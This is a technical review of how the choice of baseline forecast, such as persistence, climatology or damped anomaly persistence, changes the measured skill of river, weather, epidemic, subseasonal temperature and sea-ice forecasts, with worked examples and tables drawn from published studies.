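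Most of the 259,024 grid cells in this comparison have no gauge, so Pappenberger and colleagues ran the same hydrological model with the weather that actually occurred and treated its output as the observed flow. Any baseline that used the model could therefore be wrong only in its weather. The ranking reversed at real gauges. In a representative set of five stations, the average flow of the last 7 or 30 days and the latest flow had the lowest errors, while baselines driven by past years' weather did worst at short lead times. Errors were also up to ten times larger than in the comparison with simulated flows.

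For the continent-wide river flood warning system, Pappenberger and colleagues recommend routinely using three baselines: the latest weather repeated, the weather of 20 past years, and an average of recent weather. They also want every study of ensemble river forecasts to define and justify its benchmark.

### A river model as the baseline

Two Australian rivers help to explain why the ranking reversed at the gauges. Bennett, Robertson and colleagues (2013), in *Selecting reference streamflow forecasts to demonstrate the performance of NWP-forced streamflow forecasts*, tested a new nine-day ensemble system on the Cotter River in south-eastern Australia and the South Esk in Tasmania. They scored it against real gauges over 21 months, with four baselines:

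- the average flow for the time of year
- the latest flow repeated
- a hydrological model with no further rain
- the same model with 100 nine-day rainfall sequences from past years, taken from around the same date.

The model's error correction shifted the simulated flow to match the latest gauge reading, then let the shift fade over the following days. With this correction, the baseline driven by past rainfall was the best of the four on every measure. Persistence was about as good for the first day but much worse after that. Assuming no rain also worked well at first, but after several days the simulated soil dried out and the flow forecasts became too low.

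With the correction switched off for the Cotter, persistence beat the past-rainfall baseline for the first 36 hours. For up to a day, it also beat the model supplied with observed rainfall. An uncorrected model starts from the wrong flow, and even perfect rainfall data can't correct that error quickly. The European model had no such correction at the gauges, and Pappenberger and colleagues give this as the reason their weather-driven baselines scored poorly at short range.

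Persistence stayed useful for longer on the Cotter than on the South Esk. Bennett and colleagues measured this with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a squared-error skill score against the average flow of the test period. The score for persistence stayed positive for three days on the Cotter and for less than a day on the South Esk, although the South Esk drains an area 16 times as large. Two rivers are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a lead-time limit for persistence from one river may not hold on another.

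Climatology was the weakest baseline at short lead times and one of the weakest at long ones, where it should have been competitive. The choice of years explains much of this. The averages included the drought of 2001–2010, one of the driest periods on record in the region, while the test months were wetter than usual, so climatology forecast too little water throughout. It should also do poorly at short lead times on other rivers, because today's flow is a strong predictor of tomorrow's. At nine days, the result might differ where the record is more representative.

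The new forecasting system beat all four baselines at every lead time. Its skill against the baseline that used past rainfall is good evidence that the weather forecasts helped, because the system and that baseline used the same river model. Comparing the system with persistence alone would have greatly overstated the value of its weather forecasts at long lead times.

### Chance or persistence in short-range weather forecasts

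Weather forecasters often score yes-or-no forecasts, such as rain or fog, against chance. In *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, Mittermaier (2007) argued that an expensive weather model should instead have to beat persistence, the forecast that tomorrow will be like today. She conceded that this baseline would make forecasts look worse.

In an invented example, rain falls on 30 days out of 100. A model forecasts rain on 30 days and is right on 21 of them. Random forecasts at the same rate would average 9 hits. The equitable threat score, which subtracts those chance hits, is (21 − 9)/(39 − 9), or 0.40. If 60% of rainy days follow another rainy day, persistence gets 18 hits and an equitable threat score of 0.27. The model improves on persistence by only 0.13 out of a possible 0.73, so its skill score against persistence is about 0.17.

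If rainy days were scattered at random instead, persistence would score zero and the same model performance would give a skill score of 0.40. Skill against persistence can therefore more than double because the weather is more changeable, even if the model is no better.

Mittermaier (2008), in *The Potential Impact of Using Persistence as a Reference Forecast*, examined both effects in the UK Met Office's 2006 forecasts of rain, cloud cover and visibility. Persistence was harder to beat overall, but she warned that its accuracy can vary a good deal for these variables. A forecasting centre that uses persistence as its baseline therefore has to report how accurate persistence was in each period. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or a year of more changeable weather.

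### Ten baselines for epidemics

Forecast hubs usually compare epidemic models with the latest reported value. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, for instance, compared 28 influenza models with a baseline that carries forward the current number of hospital admissions. The COVID-19 hub's baseline adds a spread based on past weekly changes.

*Mind the Baseline* (2025) compares ten kinds of baseline on data from COVID-19 and influenza hubs. For influenza, the share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the baseline. An evaluator could therefore conclude from the same forecasts that most models are useless or that nearly all of them are useful.

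A range that wide does not require very different baselines. Suppose the models' errors are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2 times the error of a middling baseline. Half of the models would beat that baseline, but only 10% would beat one with 16% less error, and 93% would beat one with 17% more. Counting the models that beat a baseline exaggerates small differences between baselines when many models perform alike, so the size of the improvement is more informative than the count.

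*R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl* (Stapper and Funk) documents a software package with ten baseline models. These are probably close to the ones in the comparison, since Stapper published the comparison's code in *Baselines_Application_Data* (2025). The models include the latest value, an average of recent values, an average over similar dates in earlier years, a fitted trend, exponential smoothing and autoregression. In its simplest form, autoregression is damped anomaly persistence around a constant mean.

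Influenza returns most winters, so forecasters can build a baseline from earlier seasons, but in 2020 COVID-19 had no earlier seasons to average. Forecasters of a new disease therefore have fewer baselines to choose from at first, and their options change as the record grows. This makes skill in the first year hard to compare with skill in the fourth.

No baseline in *Mind the Baseline* met all of the study's criteria. One conflict was between calibration and accuracy, since the baselines whose probabilities best matched observed frequencies did not necessarily forecast well. For example, if anomalies are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the climatological distribution is perfectly calibrated and has a CRPS of $0.56s$. Persistence without a spread is as overconfident as a forecast can be, yet it has a lower, and therefore better, CRPS of $0.36s$. An evaluator would choose climatology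 here for its calibration but persistence for a harder test. Adding a correct spread to persistence resolves the conflict in theory, but a forecaster has to estimate that spread from an epidemic whose behaviour keeps changing.

Some baselines also changed the order of the models substantially. This can happen because evaluators often calculate a ratio for each week or place and then average the ratios, rather than dividing every model's overall error by the same number. In an invented example, a baseline that repeats last week's value is more accurate than a seasonal average in a quiet week but less accurate at the peak.

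| Forecast | Error, quiet week | Error, peak week | Average ratio to last value | Average ratio to seasonal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 10 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Seasonal average | 20 | 60 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Model A | 5 | 90 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Model B | 9 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Averaging the error ratios ranks model A first when the baseline is the last value and model B first when it is the seasonal average. Adding up the errors before dividing ranks B first with either baseline, while taking the geometric mean of the ratios ranks A first with either baseline. Both of these methods make the ranking independent of the baseline, but they produce opposite rankings.

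The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same under different baselines only if every model forecasts the same weeks. If model C skips the peak and has an error of 7 in the quiet week, its ratio is 0.70 against the last value, level with A, but 0.35 against the seasonal average, far ahead of both A and B. The baseline then affects how much credit a model gets for the weeks it chose to forecast.

Hubs often have to compare models that covered different dates and places, because teams join late or miss weeks. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) uses a scaled relative skill score for this comparison. The paper notes that this score is not proper, so it adds proper scores. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* notes that its choice of baseline affects the reported scores and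 that the right choice for epidemics is not obvious.

Computer simulations allow a cleaner comparison because a researcher can run the same situation many times. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests AI models' forecasts of simulated worlds, including a city-building game. The main baseline for that game adds the changes seen in other runs to the current value. This is close to anomaly persistence, with the other runs serving as the climatology. Eleven models beat this baseline, while 23 beat simple persistence and 24 beat a baseline that used the other runs' values directly. The current state and the expected change both contained useful information, since leaving out either made the baseline much easier to beat.

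### How strong a baseline should be

Murphy's rule of using the most accurate naive method as the baseline suits a test of whether an ensemble adds anything to past observations. An ensemble that does worse than a simple calculation from the archive fails that test, even if it beats a weaker baseline. The river studies show that changing the baseline can remove most of an apparently high skill score.

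The rule makes forecasts look worse than they are when an evaluator uses the test results to pick the best baseline. Suppose ten baselines are equally good in the long run, and chance shifts each one's average error in the test by about 5%, independently. The lowest of the ten errors will, on average, be about 8% below its long-run value. A forecast exactly as good as the baselines would then have an expected skill score of about −0.08. In practice the bias is usually smaller, because the baselines are all tested on the same weather and their errors shift partly together. Choosing the baseline on earlier years removes the bias.

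Forecasting centres have a reason to prefer a familiar baseline, even a weak one, because scoring against the same method every year shows whether a system is improving. Dividing by the baseline's error also removes some of the difference between easy and difficult years. But the difficulty of beating the same method still varies. Persistence is harder to beat in settled weather, and harder on the Cotter than on the South Esk. Pappenberger and colleagues point out that baselines built from observations can also improve as measurements become more detailed. A centre that keeps an old baseline for continuity should therefore publish its raw error too, so that others can recalculate the skill score against a stronger baseline.

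*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* goes further than Murphy. Under its guidelines, researchers should justify the comparison model and, if a published model has already improved significantly on simple ones, use that model as far as possible. This is the right test for a claim of scientific progress, but it no longer measures what a forecast adds to past observations. The comparison model may build on years of research, so a forecast can score worse than that model and still be valuable.

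In one of the simulated epidemics in *ForecastBench-Sim*, nineteen models beat the baseline built from changes in other runs, but only seven beat a forecast from the standard equations for how susceptible people become infected and recover. That forecast had no range of uncertainty, and the models' instructions included the equations' main inputs, such as the number of contacts and the length of infection. The equations did much worse when started from the first day's infections alone, because they then got the timing of the epidemic wrong. Expert knowledge can make a baseline much harder to beat, but how much harder depends on choices that another team might make differently.

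The past-rainfall baseline for rivers lies between these extremes. It needs a good hydrological model, and Bennett and colleagues warn that it requires extreme care, particularly in updating it with recent flows. The baseline and the forecast use the same river model, so comparing them isolates the value of the weather forecast but cannot test the river model. A centre with an uncorrected model could find that its forecast has positive skill against past rainfall on a day when the latest gauge reading would have been more accurate than both the forecast and the baseline.

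Pappenberger and colleagues say that a system has real skill if no benchmark that is cheaper to run can beat it. By this test, running the operational river model with past weather counts as a baseline for a centre that already runs the model, but not for a town that has only a gauge. The rule is sensible, but it means that two users can reasonably judge the same forecast by different standards.

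### Reporting several baselines

A set of baselines can show where the skill comes from. Suppose a river system has these errors five days ahead, in arbitrary units:

| Forecast | Error |
|---|---|
| Latest flow repeated | 10 |
| River model, no rain | 7 |
| River model, past rainfall | 6 |
| River model, forecast rainfall | 5 |
| River model, actual rainfall | 3 |

The system's skill score is 0.50 against persistence but only 0.17 against past rainfall. Most of the improvement on persistence comes from knowing how rivers drain, and better weather forecasts could reduce the error by at most another 2 units. The centre could not decide from either skill score alone whether to spend money on the river model or on rainfall forecasts.

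Using several baselines also makes it harder to hide an unfavourable comparison, but the number of baselines a system beats means little unless they use different information. In the European study, changing the period over which recent weather was averaged made little difference, so beating all of those versions would be roughly the same as beating one.

Extra baselines cannot fix a problem that affects the whole comparison. All 23 European baselines were scored against simulated flows, and both Australian baselines built from past years used data from the drought. Researchers also have to choose which result to headline. Choosing before the scores arrive is safer, although a baseline chosen in advance can prove too naive, as in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*.

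## Retrospective tests for the atmosphere, from days to weeks

For most weather variables, persistence is a good forecast for about a day. Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020) scored three baselines over the whole globe for 2017 and 2018 in *WeatherBench*, a data set for comparing machine-learning weather forecasts. The baselines were persistence and two climatologies from 1979–2016, one with a single average for each place and the other with a separate average for each calendar week. The table gives their root-mean-square errors.

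| Variable | Persistence, 3 days | Persistence, 5 days | All-year average | Weekly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa geopotential (m²/s²) | 936 | 1,033 | 1,075 | 816 |
| 850 hPa temperature (°C) | 4.23 | 4.56 | 5.51 | 3.50 |
| Temperature 2 m above ground (°C) | 3.00 | 3.27 | 6.07 | 3.19 |
| Six-hour rainfall (mm) | 3.23 | 3.24 | 2.36 | 2.32 |

The 500 hPa geopotential shows the highs and lows about 5.5 km up. An error of 100 m²/s² corresponds to about 10 metres of height. The 850 hPa level is about 1.5 km up.

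The weekly average becomes more accurate than persistence between one and two days ahead, which agrees with the error formulas. At three days, the persistence error for geopotential is 1.15 times that of the weekly average, which implies a correlation of about 0.34 between today's anomaly and the one three days later. If the correlation decays as in red noise, it falls below 0.5 after 1.9 days. The same calculation gives 1.6 days for 850 hPa temperature. The correlation falls this quickly because highs, lows and fronts outside the tropics move on within a few days.

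The lead time at which climatology overtakes persistence depends on which climatology is used. Persistence beats the all-year average at five days for both variables, because that average omits the seasonal cycle. At 850 hPa, this omission adds more to the average's squared error than the weather does. A researcher who used the all-year average could conclude that persistence is useful for at least five days, even though the weekly average beats it within two.

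Near the ground, persistence beats even the weekly average at three days, probably because the weekly average combines day and night, while a reading from three days earlier was taken at the same time of day. An average for each hour would be harder to beat. For rainfall, the persistence error at three days is already 1.39 times that of the weekly average, close to the limit of 1.41 for unrelated values.

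The seasonal average barely changes in five days, so undamped anomaly persistence would have nearly the same errors as simple persistence. Damping would help a little. Based on the implied correlations, damped anomaly persistence would have about 6% less error than the weekly average for geopotential at three days, and 2% less at five. An ensemble tested at three days should therefore have to beat damped anomaly persistence, though by day five the weekly average is almost as hard to beat.

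### Ten to fifteen days ahead

Over longer periods, the change of season also affects simple persistence. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* tested nine weather models during six large heatwaves from 2021 to 2024, all between March and July. Over all land, climatology had an error of 3.56 °C, while persistence had an error of 4.92 °C at ten days and 5.31 °C at fifteen.

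The fifteen-day figure is 1.49 times climatology's error, which is above the limit for unrelated anomalies. The excess implies that the seasonal average changed by roughly 1.7 °C or more over those fifteen days. The area where persistence forecast extreme cold was also too large, at 1.8 times the observed area at ten days and almost three times at fifteen. Seasonal warming probably explains much of this too, because an ordinary temperature for early April is unusually cold for late April where spring warming is fast.

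The study did not include anomaly persistence, which would have removed this error but still done clearly worse than climatology. Even with no seasonal change, unrelated anomalies would give an error of about 5.0 °C.

Only FuXi and ArchesWeather, two machine-learning models, had a lower average error than climatology over the six lead times, by 8.0% and 5.3%. Both produced smooth forecasts that stayed close to normal, which works like damping. The study scored single forecasts, so it does not show how ensembles from the same models would have done.

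Inside the heatwaves, persistence beat climatology, with errors of 6.0–6.4 °C against about 6.9 °C. The study interprets this as a sign that hot conditions persist for two weeks or more. But it scored only the places and times where extreme heat had occurred, and selecting cases by their outcome puts climatology at a disadvantage. If the outcome is $a_t$ above normal and anomalies are normally distributed, the expected squared errors are

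$$\text{climatology: } a_t^2 \qquad \text{anomaly persistence: } (1-r)^2a_t^2 + (1-r^2)s^2$$

For an outcome 2.5 standard deviations above normal, anomaly persistence beats climatology once the correlation exceeds 0.08, whereas over all cases the correlation must exceed 0.5. Beating climatology on such outcomes is therefore evidence of some memory, but perhaps very little. A forecaster also cannot use persistence only before heatwaves, because she does not know when they will come.

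### The forecast skill horizon

Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher of ECMWF, in *The forecast skill horizon* (2015), used that term for the lead time at which an ensemble stops being better than the climatological distribution. They compared the CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble with that of a climatological distribution at successive lead times, until the difference vanished. The horizon was 16 to 23 days for values at single grid points and times, and later for averages over larger areas and longer periods, because averaging removes the small, fast features that become unpredictable first.

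The horizon depends on the test as well as on the atmosphere. Suppose an ensemble's CRPS is 1% better than climatology's, with a standard error of 1%. The difference is indistinguishable from zero, but 16 times as many independent cases would reduce the standard error to 0.25% and make the skill clear. Correcting the model's bias also matters, because a biased ensemble's score becomes worse than climatology's and continues to worsen, whereas a perfect ensemble's score approaches climatology's without ever becoming worse.

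*Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ECMWF's ensemble for 2016–2024. It scored weekly values in week 3 (days 19–25) and week 4 (days 26–32) by RPSS, with five categories that were equally likely over the previous 20 years. After ECMWF's standard bias correction, the ensemble scored 0.07–0.10 for temperature over land and 0.06–0.11 for sea-level pressure. Without the correction, both scores were below zero. For rain over land, the correction lowered the score from 0.023 to almost zero. Weekly temperature and pressure forecasts therefore had a horizon beyond four weeks only when corrected.

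Some of the temperature skill may come from warming, because categories based on the previous 20 years are about 0.3 °C too cold where the trend is 0.03 °C a year. With typical week-to-week variability, a forecast that corrected only this bias would have an RPSS of roughly 0.02 or 0.03 over land, a quarter or more of the ensemble's score.

The remaining skill varies by region. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (de Burgh-Day, Li and colleagues, 2026) mapped the skill of the Australian weather bureau's seasonal forecasting system over 38 years of hindcasts. In week 1, temperature skill was highest outside the tropics, where the model could predict individual weather systems. By week 3 those systems were no longer predictable, and most of the skill was in the tropics and over the oceans. Two machine-learning models without an ocean component had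 a similar pattern but less skill, including in the eastern equatorial Pacific. The slowly changing ocean is therefore the likely source of much of the skill, and anomaly persistence should be hardest to beat there.

### Rain in tropical Africa

For some variables, an ensemble can be worse than climatology on the first day of the forecast. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* tested nine operational ensembles in northern tropical Africa over the rainy seasons of 2007–2014, using 132 rain gauges. All nine performed worse than the reference, a 150-member climatology of nearby dates.

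The table gives the average CRPS in millimetres for ECMWF's ensemble, before and after a statistical correction.

| Region | Rain total over | Raw ensemble | Climatology | Corrected ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Sahel | 1 day | 4.50 | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| East Sahel | 1 day | 2.63 | 2.08 | 2.07 |
| Guinea Coast | 1 day | 6.99 | 5.28 | 5.20 |
| West Sahel | 5 days | 12.80 | 11.63 | 11.47 |
| East Sahel | 5 days | 8.42 | 7.07 | 6.94 |
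| Guinea Coast | 5 days | 19.69 | 16.54 | 16.33 |

The raw ensemble's error was 20–32% larger than climatology's for one-day rainfall totals and 10–19% larger for five-day totals. Ensemble size explains only about one percentage point of this. The main faults were too little spread and too much forecast rain. On the Guinea Coast in 2014, 56% of the observations were lower than the lowest ensemble member. The raw ensemble's Brier score there for whether it would rain was 0.48, much worse than the 0.25 from forecasting a 50% chance every day.

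The correction, Bayesian model averaging, replaces each ensemble member with a probability distribution and takes a weighted average of these distributions. It estimates the weights and other settings from the previous 20 days of forecasts and observations in the region. This removed most of the bias, but the corrected forecasts beat climatology by only 0.5–1.5% for one-day totals.

Even that small gain may not come from the weather model. The corrected forecast is a full distribution, while a climatology of 150 independent members scores 0.7% worse than the full distribution it represents. The 20 days of training data also show whether the current season has been wet or dry, which is a form of persistence. An evaluator could test for the effect of this persistence by applying the same fitting method to recent rainfall alone.

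Larger areas were more predictable. Against satellite estimates, the corrected forecasts beat climatology by about 4% in boxes roughly 28 km across, and by 6–11% in boxes of about 550 by 220 km. According to the study, the models' treatment of convection, the rising of warm, moist air that produces storms, may be to blame. Global models of that period could not simulate individual storms and used simplified formulas for their combined effect.

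Later work supports the idea that the atmosphere was more predictable than these ensembles suggested. In *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation for northern tropical Africa*, a neural network that used recent satellite rainfall clearly beat both climatology and a corrected ECMWF ensemble at forecasting the next day's rain. Recent observations were therefore useful, though not as simple persistence. Storms in this region mostly travel westward, so yesterday's rain to the east can be more informative than yesterday's rain at the same place.

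### Temperature four weeks ahead

Martin and colleagues directly compared damped anomaly persistence, climatology and an operational ensemble as forecasts of weekly average air temperature 2 m above the surface, for weeks centred 28 days ahead, in 2018–2022. For climatology, they used the distribution from the previous 20 years. The table gives the percentage improvement in CRPS over climatology, using a version of the score that corrects for ensemble size. The regression in the last column uses only past data and predicts each place's anomaly from the global anomaly pattern, reduced to 50 standard patterns.

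| Region | Damped anomaly persistence | ECMWF, bias-corrected | Global-pattern regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All land | −9.5 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Tropical land | −10.2 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Land outside the tropics | −9.3 | −1.6 | 1.6 |
| All ocean | −4.3 | 10.9 | 2.8 |
| Tropical ocean | 2.1 | 24.0 | 8.2 |
| Ocean outside the tropics | −7.3 | 4.6 | 0.1 |

Damped persistence beat climatology only over the tropical oceans, and the margin there was not statistically significant. Over land, ECMWF's ensemble had 8% less error than damped persistence but slightly more than climatology, so comparing it with damped persistence alone would have been misleading. Under Murphy's rule of using the most accurate simple method as the baseline, climatology is the baseline everywhere except over the tropical oceans.

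Correct damping cannot do worse than climatology, so the size of the losses needs explaining. Sampling error in the multiplier, which was fitted to 37 years of data, should worsen the CRPS by only about 1.4%.

How the baseline was built could explain more of the gap. Martin and colleagues added the noise on one grid and scored the forecasts on another. Interpolating between grids partly averages out independent noise, which makes the ensemble too narrow. If the spread shrank by a third, the CRPS would be 3% worse, and if it shrank by half, 8% worse. The baseline's climatology may also have been older than the 20-year reference. If it came from the training years, 1980–2016, it was centred on 1998, while the reference for a 2020 forecast was centred on 2009 or 2010.

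The results are therefore weak evidence about how much a well-built damped baseline would add. The difference between land and ocean is more informative, since the same method produced both. If local anomalies have no memory over tropical land after four weeks, the 10.2% loss there comes from how the baseline was built. Removing an equal loss over the tropical oceans would make damped persistence about 11% better than climatology. ECMWF's skill there would then be about 14% against damped persistence, compared with 24% against climatology. This rough estimate suggests that anomaly persistence is an important baseline for weekly temperature over tropical oceans but nearly irrelevant over land.

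The global-pattern regression is a harder test over land. It scored better there than ECMWF's ensemble both in and outside the tropics, although it beat climatology by a statistically significant margin only in the tropics. A warm Pacific can affect temperatures on distant continents weeks later, and a baseline that uses only the local anomaly misses this. Over the oceans, the ensemble was clearly better than the regression.

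These results seem to conflict with those of Guan and colleagues, who found positive skill for ECMWF over land in week 4. However, the scores weight places differently. CRPS is in degrees, so places with variable temperatures dominate the average, whereas RPSS gives equal areas roughly equal weight. Tropical land makes up more than 40% of the land area but contributes only about a quarter of climatology's total CRPS. In addition, Martin and colleagues corrected only the ensemble's average error, while ECMWF's standard method also corrects the spread by comparing each forecast with the whole distribution of the model's past forecasts.

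### Recent observations as an ingredient

Guan and colleagues used persistence to improve a forecast instead of judging it. Their method, Persistence++, works on one grid cell and one category boundary at a time, such as the temperature that the coldest fifth of weeks fall below. It estimates the probability that the target week will be below the boundary by a least-squares regression on four quantities:

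- the share of the previous 20 years in which the same date was below it
- whether the latest complete week was below it, coded 1 or 0
- whether an earlier week was below it, coded the same way
- the probability given by the weather model.

Suppose the boundary is the 80th percentile, the climatological share is 0.78 and the model's probability is 0.60. Suppose also that the regression has a constant of 0.10 and invented weights of 0.40 for climatology, 0.35 for the model, and 0.10 and 0.05 for the two past weeks. The estimate is then 0.62 if both past weeks were above the boundary and 0.77 if both were below it. The weights on the past weeks serve the same purpose as the multiplier in damped anomaly persistence, and the regression can set them near zero where anomalies don't persist.

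The full method averages Persistence++ with a second correction, which subtracts the model's average past error from its probabilities. In the 2016–2024 tests, the combination raised the RPSS of the bias-corrected ECMWF ensemble by 26–37% for temperature (about 0.03 on a score of 0.07–0.10) and 16–32% for pressure. For rain, the combination scored about three times the uncorrected ensemble's 0.023. Persistence++ alone was significantly better than the bias-corrected ensemble for every variable and week except pressure in week 4, and it contributed more than the second correction.

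Guan and colleagues retrained the method for each day's forecast using only data available by then, so later outcomes could not directly influence the regression. They used the same targets as the AI Weather Quest, a real-time forecasting competition run by ECMWF.

Some of the gain may not come from persistence, because Persistence++ also recalibrates the model's probabilities and mixes them with climatology, and either step could improve an overconfident ensemble. For temperature, the past weeks may also help by showing how far the climate has warmed since the 20-year reference period. Running the regression without the two past weeks would show what they contribute. Running it without the weather model would produce a strong baseline from past observations alone, and comparing the full regression with that baseline would show what the ensemble adds.

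## Retrospective tests for sea ice, ocean temperature and soil moisture

Anomalies in ocean temperature, sea ice and soil moisture can last for months because a large amount of heat or water has to move before they disappear. Persistence is therefore a stronger baseline for these variables than for atmospheric ones, and a study's result depends more on which version of persistence the researchers used.

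### Why these anomalies last

A layer of sea water 50 metres deep stores about 20 times as much heat per degree as all the air above it. If the layer is 1 °C warmer than normal, it typically loses an extra 20 watts per square metre, and the anomaly takes about four months to shrink to 37% of its original size. In summer, the sun warms a thinner surface layer that mixes little with the water below. If that layer is 20 metres deep, the same decay takes about seven weeks. Weather keeps adding small random anomalies while the old ones fade, so the surface temperature behaves roughly like red noise, as Klaus Hasselmann proposed in 1976.

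Thickness is the main source of memory in sea ice. Ice half a metre thicker than usual needs about 17 extra days to melt if it absorbs 100 watts per square metre. A map of ice cover may not show the extra thickness until summer, when thinner ice elsewhere has melted. Open water also absorbs more sunlight than ice, so a gap that appears early tends to grow. A forecast that includes thickness can therefore improve on a baseline that uses only ice cover.

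Soil stores water, so if the top metre has a water deficit of 30 millimetres, it stays dry until rainfall exceeds evaporation and drainage by that amount. This takes weeks or months, depending on the season and the soil.

### Moving an anomaly along with the ice edge

Anomaly persistence normally forecasts each location from that location's own earlier anomaly, which fails at the edge of the sea ice. In March, a location well inside the pack has ice every year, so its anomaly is zero even if the edge lies unusually far out to sea. By June the edge may have retreated to that location, and the relevant anomaly is then the one at the March edge.

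Spatial damped anomaly persistence, a reference forecast published in 2021, transfers the anomaly from the edge to the places where it will matter. It uses only satellite maps of ice concentration, the share of each grid cell that ice covers, and it counts a cell as icy if the concentration is at least 15%. The method has five steps:

1. For each cell and date, find the share of the previous ten years in which the cell was icy, and smooth the resulting map. This is the climatological probability.
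2. At each point on today's ice edge, subtract the climatological probability from 50%. If the edge has reached a place that is icy in only 20% of years, the anomaly is +30 percentage points.
3. Copy these anomalies to the nearest points on the line where the climatological probability is 50%. Each cell then takes the anomaly of the point on that line nearest to it. If the result contradicts today's ice map, the cell uses its own anomaly instead.
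4. Add the cell's anomaly to its climatological probability for the target date, and forecast ice if the sum is at least 50%.
5. Take a weighted average of this yes-or-no forecast and the climatological probability.

Suppose a cell has a climatological probability of 30% on the target date and an anomaly of +30 points. The sum is 60%, so the undamped forecast is ice. With a weight of 0.5, the damped forecast is a 65% chance of ice, halfway between 100% and 30%.

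The developers chose the weights using forecasts from 1989–1998. For each hemisphere, starting month and lead time, they tried every weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one with the smallest error. They then tested the method on forecasts started on the first of each month from 1999 to 2020. They measured error as the Brier score summed over the area of the map, in square kilometres. For a yes-or-no forecast, this equals the area where the forecast was wrong.

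### How the ice-edge baseline performed

The undamped version beat simple persistence from day 6 and climatology until day 15. The damped version beat simple persistence from day 3 and still beat climatology after two months, by 0.03 million km² in the Arctic (about the area of Belgium) and 0.04 million km² in the Antarctic.

The day-15 limit understates how long the anomaly stayed useful, because it compares an undamped forecast that gives only yes or no with a climatology that gives probabilities. The undamped forecast beat a yes-or-no version of climatology until day 39. Converting climatology to yes or no raised its error in the Arctic by about 0.3 million km², ten times the damped forecast's advantage at two months.

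The developers tuned the weights with the same score they used for the test, so they also measured the distance between forecast and observed edges. On that measure, the undamped forecast beat the yes-or-no climatology for 60 days in the Arctic and 43 in the Antarctic. The ranking of the methods was otherwise similar on both measures.

For the first two or three days, simple persistence was slightly better than either version. In theory it can at best tie with anomaly persistence, but that assumes an exact climatology and an anomaly measured at the place being forecast. Here the climatology comes from only ten years of data, and the anomalies come from other places. The average ice edge hardly moves in two days, so there is little seasonal change to correct, and the approximations probably add more error than the correction removes.

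The best weight on the anomaly fell to about half by day 30 for most starting months. It stayed high longest at the end of the melt season, in August and September in the Arctic and in February in the Antarctic.

For Arctic forecasts started in early August, the weight fell to a low around days 35–40, near the annual minimum of the ice, and then rose again until about day 70. Exponential damping cannot represent this later rise. The developers attribute part of this pattern to returning anomalies. The ice edge retreats from its August position and comes back in autumn to waters that may still be unusually warm or cold, so the August anomaly is a better guide to October than to September. The evidence is thin because each weight comes from ten forecasts, one for each year, and chance could produce such a dip.

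The method also cannot forecast a growing anomaly, because it multiplies the initial anomaly by a weight between 0 and 1. On 1 September 2020, ice north of Siberia was far below normal, and the method forecast the usual autumn advance from that low starting point. The ice edge barely moved, so the anomaly grew, but the forecast still beat climatology.

### Comparison with five forecasting centres

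The developers also compared their baseline with ensembles from the European (ECMWF), British, French, Korean and US forecasting centres for 1999–2010. In the Arctic, the damped baseline was about as accurate as ECMWF's ensemble, the best of the five, and clearly better than the British and Korean ones, which even the undamped yes-or-no forecast matched. In the Antarctic, the damped baseline also beat ECMWF's ensemble, particularly after day 20, and ECMWF's ensemble became worse than climatology after day 32.

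ECMWF's Arctic forecasts beat both climatology and simple persistence for weeks, which is the usual standard for skill, but they showed almost no skill against a baseline that combined the two.

The test favoured the baseline in several ways. Nobody had calibrated the models' ice forecasts, so constant biases worsened their scores, whereas the baseline's weights were based on past errors. Calibrating ice forecasts is harder than calibrating temperature forecasts, but it would have improved the models' scores. The British and Korean ensembles had only three members each. By the formula for ensemble size, a reliable three-member ensemble has an expected Brier score a third larger, and therefore worse, than the same model with unlimited members. This may account for much of the two ensembles' deficit.

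However, the coarse common grid also made the baseline less accurate. On that grid, its Arctic error reached climatology's after about 60 days, while on the original grid it was still lower at that point. The comparison is good evidence that uncalibrated ice forecasts added little to satellite maps in those years, but much weaker evidence of how much information the models contained.

### Ice memory from spring to September

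At longer lead times, the decline of Arctic sea ice can look like persistence. If two series share a downward trend that accounts for half the variance in each, their correlation is 0.5 even when their year-to-year anomalies are unrelated.

In *Benchmark seasonal prediction skill estimates based on regional indices* (2019), Walsh, Stewart and Fetterer examined this effect with ice records going back to 1953. They measured ice extent, the total area of cells with more than 15% ice. With the trend included, past extent predicted September extent several seasons ahead. Most of that skill disappeared when they removed the trend. Only a few regions had a September extent that correlated significantly with their own anomalies from more than two months earlier.

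Forecasts from spring did worst, and adding data from the decades before satellites did not help. In the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska, one reason is that ice reaches the coast every March, so March extent does not vary and leaves no anomaly to carry forward. July extent explained about 20% of the variance in an index of late-summer shipping conditions, a correlation of about 0.45. At that correlation, carrying the July anomaly forward at full strength, in standardized units, would still do slightly worse than forecasting normal conditions.

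An anomaly baseline for September ice should therefore start from the trend line and use strong damping in spring. Bushuk, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting September Arctic Sea Ice*, built one of this kind and compared it with hindcasts from 17 statistical and 17 dynamical models. Dynamical models simulate the ice, ocean and usually the atmosphere, while statistical ones use relationships in past data. The baseline was

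$$\text{trend value for September} + r\,\frac{s_{\text{Sep}}}{s_0}\,a_0$$

where $a_0$ is the latest daily anomaly from the trend, $r$ its correlation with September's anomaly, and $s_0$ and $s_{\text{Sep}}$ the two standard deviations. The ratio of the two matters here because ice extent varies much more in September than in spring. Bushuk and colleagues re-estimated every term each year from earlier years only, so the baseline contained no hindsight.

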